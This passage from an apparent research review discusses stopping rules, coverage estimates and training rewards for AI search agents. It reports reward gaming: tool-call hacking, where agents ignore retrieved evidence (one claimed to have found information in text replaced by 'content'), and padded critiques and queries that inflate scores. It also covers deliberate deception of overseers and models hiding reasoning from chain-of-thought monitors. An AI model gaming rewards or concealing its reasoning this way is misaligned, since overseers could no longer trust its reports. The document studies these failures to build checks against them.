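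A well-chosen fixed budget is also hard to beat on efficiency. When Roh and Han stopped every HotpotQA search by the 3B agent after five rounds, it answered 30.9% of the questions correctly. With HALT and generated lists, it answered 30.5% correctly and averaged 4.7 rounds. HALT's comparisons added more text to process than the shorter searches saved, but they ran quickly enough that total time fell by 14% in a test on 100 questions.

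All these results come from small collections that were certain to contain the evidence. When the 3B agent searched the whole of Wikipedia, HALT found full coverage on only 6.4% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 67.6% with the small collections, so it hardly ever shortened a search. The agent got 39.1% of those questions right, compared with 10.9% of all the questions. Full coverage was therefore a useful sign that an answer deserved more trust, even though it was too rare to serve as a stopping rule. This test used ideal lists. With generated lists, HALT found full coverage three times on a different set of 125 questions.

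A coverage rule depends on the quality of its list. HALT sets the list before the search begins, so it can't add claims about what the agent discovers later. If the doctor asks only whether the drug keeps patients out of hospital, a generated list might contain the single claim that a trial found fewer admissions. The press release matches that claim, so the agent stops there even if the release is misleading.

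Longer reports need longer lists. The system in *Don't Stop Early* (2026) breaks a research task into steps and sets conditions for sufficient evidence before each step begins. An overseer could read those conditions in advance and add missing ones, such as a check of the registry. Under-search is probably easiest to prevent at this point, because the overseer needs to know what good evidence would look like but not what it will show.

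### Rules that the agent can't override

Putting a stopping rule in an agent's instructions often has little effect. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the agents correctly called 97–100% of a broken tool's results useless. Yet after five such results in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of the questions and kept searching on the rest until they ran out of actions.

The researchers then had the agent's software enforce a rule for giving up. Once the agent had judged five results in a row useless, it could only answer. This raised every model's success rate with the broken tool. Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate, averaged over six patterns of working and broken searches, rose from 50.1% to 59.8%. Models given the same rule only in the prompt all succeeded less often than they did when the software enforced it.

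Zhang and colleagues tested what the agents were responding to by comparing decisions made at the same step of different runs. In some runs, every result so far had been useless, while in others the latest result was useless but an earlier one had been useful. An agent that considers only how many steps it has taken is equally likely to stop in both cases, but one that responds to accumulating failure is more likely to stop in the first. With the enforced rule, the four open-weight models were 33–37 percentage points more likely to stop in the first case. When the rule was given in words, two of them were 8–9 points more likely to stop in the first case and the other two were less likely to. An overseer with enough logs could make the same comparison to check whether an agent follows its stopping instructions.

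An agent can stop searching at a sensible time and still give an unreliable answer. On 284 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 received five useless results in a row, and the software then made it answer. It answered from memory, getting 114 right and 170 wrong. A doctor would be better off being told that the search had failed.

Software can also prevent an agent from stopping too soon. Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, did this with an agent trying to improve a wildfire model. A separate program monitored the agent and sent summaries of its evidence to a second language model, which judged whether the work met the terms of the task. If it didn't, the program reopened the search. Srinivasan and Paragiri argue that a prompt can't do this, because the agent reads it at the start and it has no effect once the agent has stopped. They had earlier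 added a paragraph of advice to the prompt, and the agent still stopped after one shallow pass.

Only two logged runs support the claim that the program helps prevent agents from stopping too early. In one, the program rejected a result that looked finished, and the agent tried more combinations before keeping the model it had started with. In the other, the program kept the agent from stopping at a candidate whose score was too close to the starting model's to count as an improvement. These runs show that an outside program can extend a search, but not that a longer search leads to better results. When the agent is running experiments, each extension also gives it more chances of a lucky result, so the overseer needs to count the extra attempts.

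In another run, it mattered that the program's judge looked at more than the overall score. Two candidates scored 0.6774 and 0.6767, a difference well within chance. The judge rejected the higher-scoring one because it had become much worse at predicting fires in northern forests. A rule that ended the search at the best overall score would have kept that candidate.

### Estimating what is still missing

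A list of claims doesn't help when a question requires every relevant document. If a doctor asks whether a drug has ever caused liver failure in a trial, the agent needs to know how many trials it has missed. People who review large collections of documents have the same problem, and two statistical methods can estimate how much of the relevant evidence has been found, even when nobody has a complete list of it.

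Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, dealt with reviewers who read documents in an order chosen by a machine learning system, with the most promising first. A long run of irrelevant documents tempts the reviewers to stop, but it may only mean that the system ranks some relevant documents badly. Their solution is to draw a random sample from the unread documents and test whether coverage could still be below a target. If $K$ of the $M$ unread documents are relevant, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains none of them is

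$$\frac{\binom{M-K}{n}}{\binom{M}{n}} \approx \left(1 - \frac{n}{M}\right)^{K}.$$

Suppose an agent has found 25 relevant trials in a registry and left 1,000 entries unread. Its coverage is below 80% only if it missed at least seven relevant trials. In that case, a random sample of about 350 unread entries would have less than a 5% chance of including none of them. An agent that reads such a sample and finds nothing relevant can therefore claim at least 80% coverage with 95% confidence. To claim at least 95% coverage with the same confidence, it would have to rule out two or more missed trials, which requires a sample of 777.

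In Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's tests on past reviews, the method reliably reached its coverage targets but saved only 17% of the reading on average. The older rules of thumb they compared it with were inconsistent. Reading hundreds of extra entries is a smaller burden for an agent than for a person, so the method may suit agents better. It requires a complete list to sample from, which a registry has and the open web doesn't. It also assumes the agent recognises a relevant trial when it reads one.

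Capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count animals, needs no such list. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later see how many of a second catch carry marks. An overseer can do the same with two separate searches. If the searches find $n_1$ and $n_2$ relevant items, with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Suppose one search finds 20 relevant trials, another finds 15, and 10 appear in both. The second search found half of the first one's trials. If it also found half of all the trials that exist, there are 30 in total. Together the searches found $20 + 15 - 10 = 25$ different trials, or about 83% of that total. With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. A standard calculation gives a plausible total of 25 to about 36, so coverage could be as low as 69%.

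The calculation assumes that finding a trial in one search makes it no more likely to turn up in the other. Two copies of one model break this assumption because they tend to write similar queries and miss the same items. For example, suppose there are 40 relevant trials, 20 easy to find and 20 hard, and each copy has a 90% chance of finding any easy trial and a 10% chance of finding any hard one. On average, each copy finds 20 trials and they share 16.4, so the formula estimates a total of about 24. Together the copies have found 23.6 different trials, so their coverage appears to be 97% when it is actually 59%.

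An overseer can reduce this error by making the searches differ. One could query a trial registry while the other follows references from published papers, or models from two companies could search separately. Searches of deliberately different sources may overlap too little, which makes coverage look worse than it is, but this mistake is safer because it leads the agent to keep looking. Neither method can count trials that no search can reach, such as the unpublished company trials that carried most of the weight in one of the Cochrane meta-analyses.

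## What happens when search quality is rewarded in training?

Training can shape an agent's search habits, which stopping rules only restrain. A developer who wants a careful agent could reward careful searching. But training reinforces whatever behavior earns the reward, which can include searching that only looks careful, so the result depends heavily on exactly what the reward measures.

### What answer-only rewards teach

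*Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) questions whether an agent rewarded for correct answers will also learn to search well. Most developers of search agents assume it will, but the paper notes that few studies had tested this. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on final answers alone. By step 50, it searched on almost every question, including those it could answer from memory. The share of its searches made after it already had enough evidence kept rising and approached half.

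This reward doesn't penalize unnecessary searches, and searching sometimes corrects an answer that would otherwise be wrong, so training teaches the agent to search by default. However, the figure of one half comes from a single training run. In tests on seven sets of questions, an agent trained with Search-R1, a popular answer-only method, made redundant searches 18.9% of the time. It also searched on 82.8% of the questions it could have answered without searching.

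When Tang and colleagues deducted a fixed amount for searching, the agent learned to avoid searches it needed. The number of searches fell sharply, accuracy dropped below that of the answer-only agent, and training collapsed at around step 250. A fixed penalty also can't adjust as the model learns. The share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

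Their own method, SAAS, adjusts the penalty to each question. The model attempts every question both with and without the search tool. If it succeeds at least twice without the tool, every search costs reward. If it succeeds only with the tool, an attempt that makes $N$ searches receives

$$R_{\text{search}} = -\alpha \max(0,\, N - N_{\min}),$$

where $N_{\min}$ is the smallest number of searches in any correct attempt and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty applies only to correct answers, and only after a first stage of training on answers alone.

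A 3B model trained this way answered 45.8% of questions correctly, with an average of 1.13 searches per question. The most accurate rival method answered 43.6% correctly with 1.89 searches. The 7B version made fewer than half as many searches as the same rival but was about one percentage point less accurate. When the penalties applied from the start of training, the 3B model's accuracy fell to 40.9%.

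SAAS reduces waste, but like Xie and colleagues' estimate of unnecessary searches, it doesn't reward searches that confirm a correct answer. If the two drug agents' runs were attempts at the same question, $N_{\min}$ would be 1, and the second agent would lose reward for checking the registry and searching for failed trials.

### A reward built from foraging theory

*Scent of Knowledge* (Qian and Liu, 2025) is a direct attempt to train an agent using foraging theory. Its system, InForage, learns its search behavior from a reward, whereas West and Dragut wrote their rules for leaving a patch by hand. Qian and Liu treat retrieved documents as patches, and the model's reasoning and queries as expressions of scent. This stretches the original idea, in which scent came from the cues on a source.

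The reward for a run is

$$R = \beta^{\max(0,\,T-2)}\,(S + \alpha C),$$

where $S$ is the score for the final answer, $C$ is evidence coverage and $T$ is the number of steps. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both lie between 0 and 1. The shortest possible search has two steps, one to search and one to answer, so the efficiency factor $\beta$ applies only from the third step. An agent that finds good evidence and then answers wrongly still earns something for its coverage.

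With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.9$, for example, a run that answers correctly in two steps with half of the evidence earns $1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 1.10$. A run that answers correctly in three steps with all of the evidence earns $0.9 \times 1.2 = 1.08$. The less thorough run gets the higher reward because the extra step reduces the whole reward, including the part for the answer, by a tenth, or 0.12, while missing half of the evidence reduces it by only 0.1.

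Thoroughness can still raise the average reward if it makes the answers more reliable. Suppose the first drug agent finds half of the evidence in two steps and is right 80% of the time, while the second finds all of it and is right 90% of the time. The first agent's average reward is $0.8 + 0.1 = 0.90$. The second's is $0.9 \times 1.1 = 0.99$ if its check takes one extra step, but only $0.81 \times 1.1 = 0.89$ if it takes two. InForage reduces the reward by the same proportion for every extra step, whereas the marginal value theorem takes into account what the same effort could gain elsewhere.

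To calculate coverage, Qian and Liu needed questions that each had a list of the right pages. Annotators started from a factual claim, searched Google, and collected further claims from the pages they found. GPT-4o then wrote a question that required at least four of these claims together. After annotators had built 500 examples this way, GPT-4o generated 20,000 on its own, each with the web addresses that supported its answer. All the pages dated from the first three months of 2025, which made it harder for a model to answer from memory.

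InForage averaged 41.0% across eight sets of questions, compared with 35.6% for the best baseline, a version of Search-R1. The gap was widest on the researchers' own questions, where they scored 44.1% and 29.2%. Without that set, the averages were 40.6% and 36.5%.

Accuracy fell consistently when Qian and Liu removed the reward for coverage. Removing the efficiency factor also reduced accuracy on every question set except their own, probably because its questions need longer searches. Research agents mostly face questions of that kind, so this exception is a reason not to penalize them for every step. Accuracy also fell without the new training data or the initial fine-tuning on worked examples, so the reward may not explain all of InForage's lead over Search-R1. InForage is an early result, and its main comparison used 3B models.

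Later projects still rewarded coverage but replaced the list of correct pages, which takes a lot of work to make. *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites InForage and adapts its reward to conversations. For a question with a short answer, the agent earns the full reward if the retrieved text contains the correct answer, even if that text is a press release. For longer answers, the reward depends on how many words the retrieved text shares with the correct answer.

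Such a measure also misses pages that matter because they change what the agent does next. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removed single documents from agents' searches to see what changed. Across 23,322 observations, how useful a document looked on its own had almost no correlation (−0.026) with its effect on the rest of the search. About 36% of the documents the agents read were "bridges", which seemed to contribute little directly but changed the agent's next steps. The paper cautions that its scores for direct usefulness were skewed, which makes the 36% figure less reliable.

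Paul, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *PROGRESS*, reward the queries instead of the pages. A larger model lists the queries that a question requires, and a judge matches the agent's queries against the list. If $P$ is the share of the agent's queries that match and $Q$ is the share of the list that it covers, the reward is

$$F = \frac{2PQ}{P+Q}.$$

An agent that makes exactly the two queries on a list scores 1. If it adds four irrelevant ones, $P$ falls to one third and the score to 0.5, so padding lowers the reward. But a useful query also lowers the reward if the larger model left it off the list. If the list for the drug question omitted the trial registry, an agent that made both listed queries and also checked the registry would score 0.8.

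The method improved searching more than answering. On three sets of questions that each require several facts, the retrieved text contained the correct answer for 45.0% of questions, compared with 38.7% for Search-R1. The share of questions answered correctly rose only from 28.6% to 30.2%. These were again 3B models, which may have had trouble using the text they retrieved.

### Paying only for what is new

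Coverage rewards usually score a run as a whole. Other methods score each step by how much it adds. One of them, which *A²TGPO* (2026) builds on, asks how likely the model is to give the correct answer $a^*$ before and after a step. If that probability is $p_t(a^*)$ after step $t$, the step's information gain is

$$\text{IG}_t = p_t(a^*) - p_{t-1}(a^*).$$

*IG-Search* (2026) instead compares the model's confidence in the correct answer given the retrieved documents with its confidence given random ones.

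Suppose the drug does work. Opening the press release raises the probability of a correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, and checking the registry then raises it to 0.85. The agent earns 0.6 for opening the press release and 0.05 for checking the registry. If the press release is misleading, opening it lowers that probability and checking the registry raises it again, so the check earns most of the reward. An agent therefore has to train on many misleading sources before it learns from this reward to check them.

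A run can gain information from its searches and still end in a wrong answer. *CIGPO* (2026) added up the information gain in each run and found that the total averaged 4.06 in correct runs and 2.10 in wrong ones. The paper notes that the difference may be partly due to easier questions in the correct runs.

Rewarding changes has one clear advantage over rewarding every relevant page. Let $\Phi(s_t)$ be a running total that measures how much useful evidence the agent has after step $t$. If each step earns only the change in that total, a run of $T$ steps earns

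$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})\right] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so the sum depends only on where the run starts and ends. If each relevant page earned 0.1 instead, twenty copies of a press release would earn 2.0, twice as much as a correct answer worth 1. Under the formula above, the last nineteen copies add nothing unless they raise the total usefulness of the evidence. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) uses a reward of this kind, scoring each search by how much it changes the usefulness of all the evidence so far.

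This technique is called potential-based shaping. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states two conditions, from a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues, under which it leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The first is that the total must return to zero at the end. The extra rewards then add up to the same amount for every complete run from the same start, so they can speed up learning without changing which run scores best. The second is that the extra rewards and the main reward must discount the future at the same rate.

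Some developers deliberately break the first condition. *Tev* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, gives an agent a quarter of its final progress score as reward. This favours runs that end with more progress, but runs that reach the same final state earn the same reward regardless of how they got there.

*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) applies the idea to facts. Its agent, FactAgent, writes down facts from each set of search results and later sees only those notes, the question and the latest results. The software groups facts that mean the same thing, then estimates what each group is worth by comparing several attempts at the same question. If $N$ attempts recorded a fact, $S$ of those were correct, and $\bar r$ is the share of all attempts that were correct, the fact's value with the paper's settings is

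$$V = \frac{S + 0.5}{N + 1} - \bar r.$$

The running total is $\Phi = \tanh(\sum V)$, where the sum covers the distinct facts recorded so far and $\tanh$ keeps the total between −1 and 1.

For example, suppose that four of eight attempts at the drug question are correct, including all three that record that the trial changed its main goal. That fact is worth $3.5/4 - 0.5 = 0.375$, and an agent that records it first earns about 0.36. Repeating it in other words earns nothing. If all eight attempts record the press release's claim, that claim is worth $4.5/9 - 0.5 = 0$. A fifth of the reward for each fact goes to the search that found it.

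However, the running total can be inflated. The formula pulls the estimated success rate of a rarely recorded fact towards one half. If all eight attempts fail, a fact that only one of them recorded is therefore worth $0.5/2 - 0 = 0.25$. On very hard questions, an agent could earn reward by writing down distinct but irrelevant facts. The paper reports no such padding, but its rule against counting a fact twice wouldn't prevent it. If all eight attempts succeed, a fact that only one recorded is instead worth $1.5/2 - 1 = -0.25$. For example, if seven attempts rely on an accurate press release and one also checks the registry, the formula penalises the extra check.

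The paper also describes its reward as preserving the best behaviour, but the 1999 guarantee may not apply. As written, the reward doesn't return the total to zero at the end, and it credits each change to individual steps instead of to everything that led up to it.

FactAgent's 7B version still answered 51.2% of questions correctly across seven sets, compared with 48.0% for the best rival. Without the rewards for facts, its accuracy fell to 40.5%, and on questions that require several facts it fell from 45.8% to 31.4%. That drop probably overstates the benefit of rewarding facts in general, because FactAgent can see only its own notes and so depends unusually heavily on learning to take good ones. Search-R1, which has no such restriction, reached 43.2% with answer-only rewards.

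### Tool-call hacking

All of these rewards concern what an agent retrieves or writes down, but an agent can retrieve excellent evidence without using it. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls one form of this problem tool-call hacking, in which an agent earns high reward by making correctly formatted tool calls and giving correct answers, while its reasoning and actions don't causally depend on what the tools return. Search tools are especially vulnerable because nobody can see directly whether a paragraph influenced an answer, whereas a wrong result from a calculator usually produces a visible error.

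Ma and colleagues describe two symptoms. The first is that the agent narrows its choice of tools. If $p_i$ is the share of calls that go to tool $i$ and there are $K$ tools, they measure variety as

$$\tilde H = -\frac{\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log K},$$

which is 1 when the agent uses every tool equally and 0 when it uses only one. This number fell as they trained DeepResearcher, an existing agent whose rewards cover only format and final answers. When they trained a version of it with more tools, 94.6% of its calls went to web search and only 3.2% to the browser that opens pages. Narrow tool use is weak evidence of hacking by itself, since one tool may simply suit most questions, but an agent that rarely opens pages is answering largely from snippets or memory.

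The second symptom is that changing the retrieved text doesn't change the agent's reasoning or answer. In one demonstration, Ma and colleagues replaced everything a tool returned with the single word "content". DeepResearcher still wrote that it had found the information and moved on to its next step. The researchers say they saw this behaviour consistently, but they give no rate.

### Rewarding proof that the agent used its evidence

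Their remedy, Proof-of-Use, first makes evidence traceable by giving every item that a tool returns an identifier. Before reasoning about a set of results, the agent must state whether they were helpful and, if so, cite the identifiers of the items it will use. It earns +1 for each step where this verdict and the citations are well formed and consistent with each other, and the citations refer to real items. Otherwise it earns −1. An agent can satisfy these rules without reading anything, so the reward has a second part that tests the verdict.

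The software picks a step and changes its evidence. If the agent called the results helpful, the software replaces the cited items with text on an unrelated topic. If it called them unhelpful, the software replaces one item with a passage, written by a language model, that looks relevant but need not be true. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives the verdict "helpful" with the real evidence, and $q'$ the probability after the change. The reward is

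$$R_{\text{swap}} = \begin{cases} q - q' & \text{if the verdict was "helpful",} \\ q' - q & \text{if it was "unhelpful".} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the agent cites the registry entry and calls it helpful with a probability of 0.9. If the software replaces the entry with a page about gardening and the probability falls to 0.2, the agent earns the difference, 0.7. If the probability falls only to 0.85, the agent earns 0.05, because its verdict hardly depended on the entry. The main experiments tested one step per run.

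The third part of the reward scores the answer. Early in training, it depends mostly on whether a language model judges that the cited evidence supports the answer. As accuracy improves, it depends increasingly on whether the answer is correct. The final reward is the average of the three parts, or −1 if the run breaks the required format.

Because the three parts of the reward have equal weight, a wrong answer can earn more than a correct one. A correct answer from memory earns nothing for citations or the swap test, so its reward is at most 1/3. Late in training, a run with perfect citations and 0.7 on the swap test earns about 0.57 even if its answer is wrong. A developer might accept this to teach good habits, but it also encourages agents to search when they don't need to.

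Ma and colleagues tested a 7B model, Proof-of-Use, on seven sets of questions and compared it with DeepResearcher trained on the same tools. A language model judged Proof-of-Use right on 67.4% of questions on average and DeepResearcher on 60.2%. The gap was smaller, 57.2 to 52.6, when answers were scored by how many words they shared with the correct ones, and Proof-of-Use came second on three of the seven sets. Its training rewarded a judge's approval, which may have helped it more on the first measure. A model that had only imitated worked examples in the Proof-of-Use format averaged 41.9%, so the format alone doesn't explain the result.

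The researchers also gave the agents medical questions and added a tool that didn't help answer them. With this tool, the original DeepResearcher's score on the BioASQ question set fell from 38.9 to 31.8, while Proof-of-Use's fell only from 45.6 to 43.9.

Further experiments changed one part of the reward at a time. Testing two steps per run instead of one made training steadier and improved the final result, which is the main evidence that the swap test helps. Without the gradual shift from rewarding support to rewarding correctness, the agent learned more slowly and its final result was worse. Removing the reward for a supported answer made training unstable and often caused it to collapse.

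### A verdict is not an answer

The swap test shows that the agent's stated verdict responds to the evidence, but tool-call hacking is about whether its reasoning and answer do. An agent could learn to notice when a page is off topic, call it unhelpful, and still answer from memory. The judge of support doesn't rule this out, because a remembered answer can match the cited page.

The test also rewards the agent more for noticing whether a passage is on topic than for noticing whether it is true. A page about gardening is easy to reject, but an overseer needs to know whether the agent would notice that a registry entry contradicts the press release. When the verdict was "unhelpful", the agent even earns reward for responding more favorably to a plausible passage that may be false, such as a manufacturer's misleading press release.

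Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Search-G1*, move the test to the answer. They delete the retrieved text from a finished run, keep the question and the agent's written reasoning, and have the model answer again. If the answer changes, they count it as dependent on the evidence. Doing this for every run would be expensive, so they train a small predictor to estimate the result from the model's internal state. A correct answer that follows a search earns

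$$R = 1 + \lambda\, d\,(1 - b) - \eta\, c,$$

where $d$ is the predicted dependence on evidence, $b$ is the predicted chance that the model could have answered without searching, and $c$ is 1 if it searched more than once. The constants $\lambda$ and $\eta$ set the weights. A correct answer without a search earns a bonus that grows with $b$. Every correct answer outranks every wrong one, unlike in Proof-of-Use.

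They also used several rival methods to train agents with the same model and search engine. The table shows results for 7B agents on Natural Questions. For the third column, they took runs in which the agent had searched and answered correctly, altered a fact that contained the answer, and counted how often the agent's answer stayed the same.

| What training rewarded | Correct answers | Answer unchanged after the fact was altered | Searches per question |
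|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (instructions only) | 35.2% | 6.1% | 2.17 |
| Final answers (Search-R1) | 41.7% | 4.6% | 3.09 |
| Information gain | 48.0% | 5.0% | 2.76 |
| An LLM judge's view of evidence support | 47.0% | 3.3% | 2.98 |
| Fewer needless searches (SAAS) | 48.6% | 3.8% | 2.05 |
| Dependence on evidence (Search-G1) | 51.2% | 2.8% | 1.86 |

Rewarding information gain improved accuracy but didn't make answers depend more on evidence than answer-only training did. Zhao and colleagues found no accuracy gain from a similar reward, so the improvement may depend on the set-up. The share of unchanged answers was low for every method, which suggests that these agents rarely ignored the evidence entirely, at least on questions where they searched and answered correctly.

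An agent can become less dependent on evidence with little change in accuracy. Removing the reward for dependence lowered the 7B agent's accuracy on another set of questions only from 47.5% to 46.3%, but a combined score for answering from memory when possible and responding to altered evidence otherwise fell from 0.978 to 0.829. When people checked the answers to 600 shared questions, however, 36.0% of Search-G1's were both correct and supported, compared with 35.5% for the agent trained with an LLM judge. Search-G1's advantage on the altered-fact test therefore didn't clearly carry over to human judgements of support.

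The deletion test also has limits. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that deleting text may change an answer simply because the altered run is unfamiliar to the model. Their reward also penalizes a second search, as SAAS does, so the second drug agent would again lose reward for searching the registry.

Their predictor also became less accurate as the agent trained. When they left it unchanged, its AUC for dependence on evidence fell to about 0.6 by step 150, not far above chance. When they refitted it every 25 steps, after repeating the deletion test on a separate pool of 300 questions, its AUC at step 150 was almost 0.9. The agent may have learned to exploit the original predictor, or it may merely have changed in ways the predictor hadn't been fitted to handle. In both cases, a developer who kept the original predictor would have ended up with a reward close to noise.

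## Which search signals could an agent fake, and which checks hold up?

Cheng and colleagues' predictor lost most of its value as the agent it scored continued training. Goodhart's law describes this kind of failure. In search, a signal that predicts quality in ordinary runs may stop predicting it once an agent is selected for producing that signal.

A signal is useful to an overseer if it appears much more often in good runs than in bad ones. If the signal $s$ is a query to the trial registry, its strength as evidence is the likelihood ratio

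$$\Lambda = \frac{P(s \mid \text{careful run})}{P(s \mid \text{careless run})}.$$

Suppose half of an agent's runs are careful, and that 80% of the careful runs and 10% of the careless ones include a registry query. The query is 8 times as common in careful runs, so a run that includes it has an 89% chance of being careful. The developer then rewards the query, and after training it appears in 95% of careful runs and 90% of careless ones. It is now only 1.06 times as common in careful runs, and that chance falls to 51%.

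The law includes the word "may" because the reward could also make more runs careful. If the share of careful runs rose from 50% to 80%, the agent would be better, even though the registry query no longer separated its good runs from its bad ones. But the developer would need another signal to detect the improvement.

Training can raise the ratio's denominator only if a careless run can produce the signal, so the signals that take the least work to imitate are most at risk.

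### Faking without deception

An agent can learn to fake a signal without intending to mislead anyone, or even knowing that an overseer exists. If registry queries earn reward whether or not the agent uses the results, training reinforces queries whose results it ignores as well as those it checks carefully. Tool-call hacking can arise this way.

An agent deliberately deceives when it acts in order to give its overseer a false belief. It can do this without having been rewarded for the particular signal it fakes. For example, an agent might learn from other tasks that people accept work that looks thorough, and then pad its search log even if nobody had ever scored one. So an agent that fakes a signal isn't necessarily trying to deceive, and an agent with no history of faking rewarded signals could still deceive.

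Learned faking and deception need different remedies. Removing a signal from the reward takes away the cause of learned faking, but it does much less to prevent deception, because a deceptive agent can fake any signal it expects an overseer to read.

### What would it take to fake each signal?

In the table, E marks an entry that rests on experiments and A marks one that rests on argument.

| Signal | What it indicates in ordinary runs | Cost of producing the appearance | Independent check |
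|---|---|---|---|
| Number of searches | Some effort, but beyond about 14 searches on hard questions, more searching predicts little (E) | Almost nothing: one more tool call (A) | Count distinct queries and new pages in the search tool's own log (A) |
| Source variety | A better-rated report and, less clearly, a more accurate one (E) | Low: open one page on each of several sites (A) | Trace pages to their original source and count the originals (A) |
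| Citations | A claim that a reader can trace (A) | Low: agents already cite pages that don't support the claim (E) | Open the page and judge whether it supports the claim (E) |
| Expressed doubt | A higher chance of error, if the agent states it at the end (E) | Almost nothing: a few cautious phrases (A) | Compare stated confidence with results on questions with known answers (E) |
| New information per step | Progress towards an answer (E) | Fairly low: retrieve pages that are new but irrelevant (A) | Recompute novelty and relevance from the raw results (A) |
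| Coverage of required claims | A much better chance of being right (E) | Low if the agent writes the list of claims, higher if someone else does (A) | Have a separate model match each claim to the retrieved text (E) |
| Dependence on evidence | An answer that came from what the agent retrieved (E) | High: the answer has to change when the evidence does (A) | Alter or delete the evidence and have the agent answer again (E) |

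Whether an agent gains by misstating its doubt depends on the scoring. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of being right, and a developer scores its stated confidence against the true answer with the Brier score, where lower is better. Stating 70% gives an average score of 0.42, while stating 95% gives 0.545 and stating 50% gives 0.5. So on questions with known answers, the agent does best by reporting its real chances. On a question with no known answer, a grader can reward only the tone, so cautious phrases score as well as real uncertainty.

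### Two observed cases of padding

Developers have caught models padding their output to raise a process score in two tasks close to research. In the first, from January 2026, models compare two responses to a request, critique each and pick the better one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that even strong models often picked correctly for poor reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's critiques were flawed in 26% of the cases it got right. The researchers therefore added a reward for critiques that matched human ones.

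Researchers training a model to write critiques began by measuring recall, the share of the human critic's points that the model also made. Evidence coverage is the same kind of measure. In a test on 49 examples, a recall measure had agreed with human judgements of critique quality 94% of the time, more than any alternative they tried. But when they used recall as the reward, the model learned to write too many critiques, and its reward rose while its performance on benchmarks fell.

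Wang and colleagues then switched to the F1 score, which Paul and colleagues used for queries. It also counts precision, the share of the model's own points that match. After longer training, however, the model began to repeat identical critiques, which could raise its score. Suppose the human critic makes four points, and the model makes four, two of which match. Precision and recall are both 0.5, so the F1 score is 0.5, just short of what the reward requires. If the model repeats one matching point and the grader counts it again, precision rises to 3/5 and the F1 score to 0.545, enough for the full process reward. To counter this, the researchers instructed the grader to look for repetition first.

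The second case is *CoRe*, a June 2026 paper from TikTok researchers (unrelated to the agent benchmark study of the same name). It describes a model that rewrites people's video searches using the last video they watched. The model received a higher reward when its rewritten query was more relevant to videos people had clicked than to videos they had ignored. During a pilot, it learned to pad queries with clauses covering several things the user might have meant. This raised the reward because the model that scored relevance slightly favoured shared words, and the clicked videos covered a wider range of meanings.

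The reward measures kept improving throughout. The researchers noticed the problem only because they also tracked the average query length and the share of queries that hit the 30-token limit, neither of which was part of the reward. They then added a penalty for length and for hitting the limit, which reduces the reward by about 3% at most. In a comparison on the same week of data, the penalty lowered the average length from 27.6 tokens to 22.9 and the share of cut-off queries from 82% to 38%. The queries also became more relevant to the videos people had clicked.

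Neither model was a research agent, and neither paper measures how often such padding occurs. But an agent rewarded for covering a list of claims, or for queries that match a list, has a similar incentive to pad. In both cases, the model looked better when judged by its reward, but a simple measure that the reward left out exposed the problem.

### Visible reasoning as evidence

Many research agents write out their reasoning between actions, and this text looks like the most direct evidence of whether a search was careful. How far an overseer can rely on it is part of what researchers call monitorability. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

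*Monitoring Monitorability* (2026) reports that monitors that read an agent's reasoning did better than monitors that saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what their reasoning showed, which suggested they might also be unable to disguise it.

More recent results are less reassuring. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied two abilities that make visible reasoning less informative: solving problems without writing anything down, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. Better pretraining and some changes in model design improved models' ability to solve problems without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over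 written reasoning. OpenAI's March report had found that this control quickly decreased with more training after pretraining, so the effect of training on it seems to vary. Wang, Low and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from tests of models before release. The technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than AISI had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes.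 The models AISI had tested before could only solve problems that would take at most about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when explicitly told to, though they had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how common such omissions are in ordinary use.

An agent's statement that "the registry confirms this" is now weaker evidence than a registry page in the log. If a thought is missing from the written reasoning, that also reveals less than it used to, because the model may have worked it out without writing it down. Overseers should still take it seriously when an agent writes that it is guessing, at least if training hasn't penalised such remarks.

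Training might also make reasoning more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a reward for reasoning that carries more information about the model's output. If $C$ is the reasoning and $Y$ the output, the quantity is their mutual information,

$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C),$$

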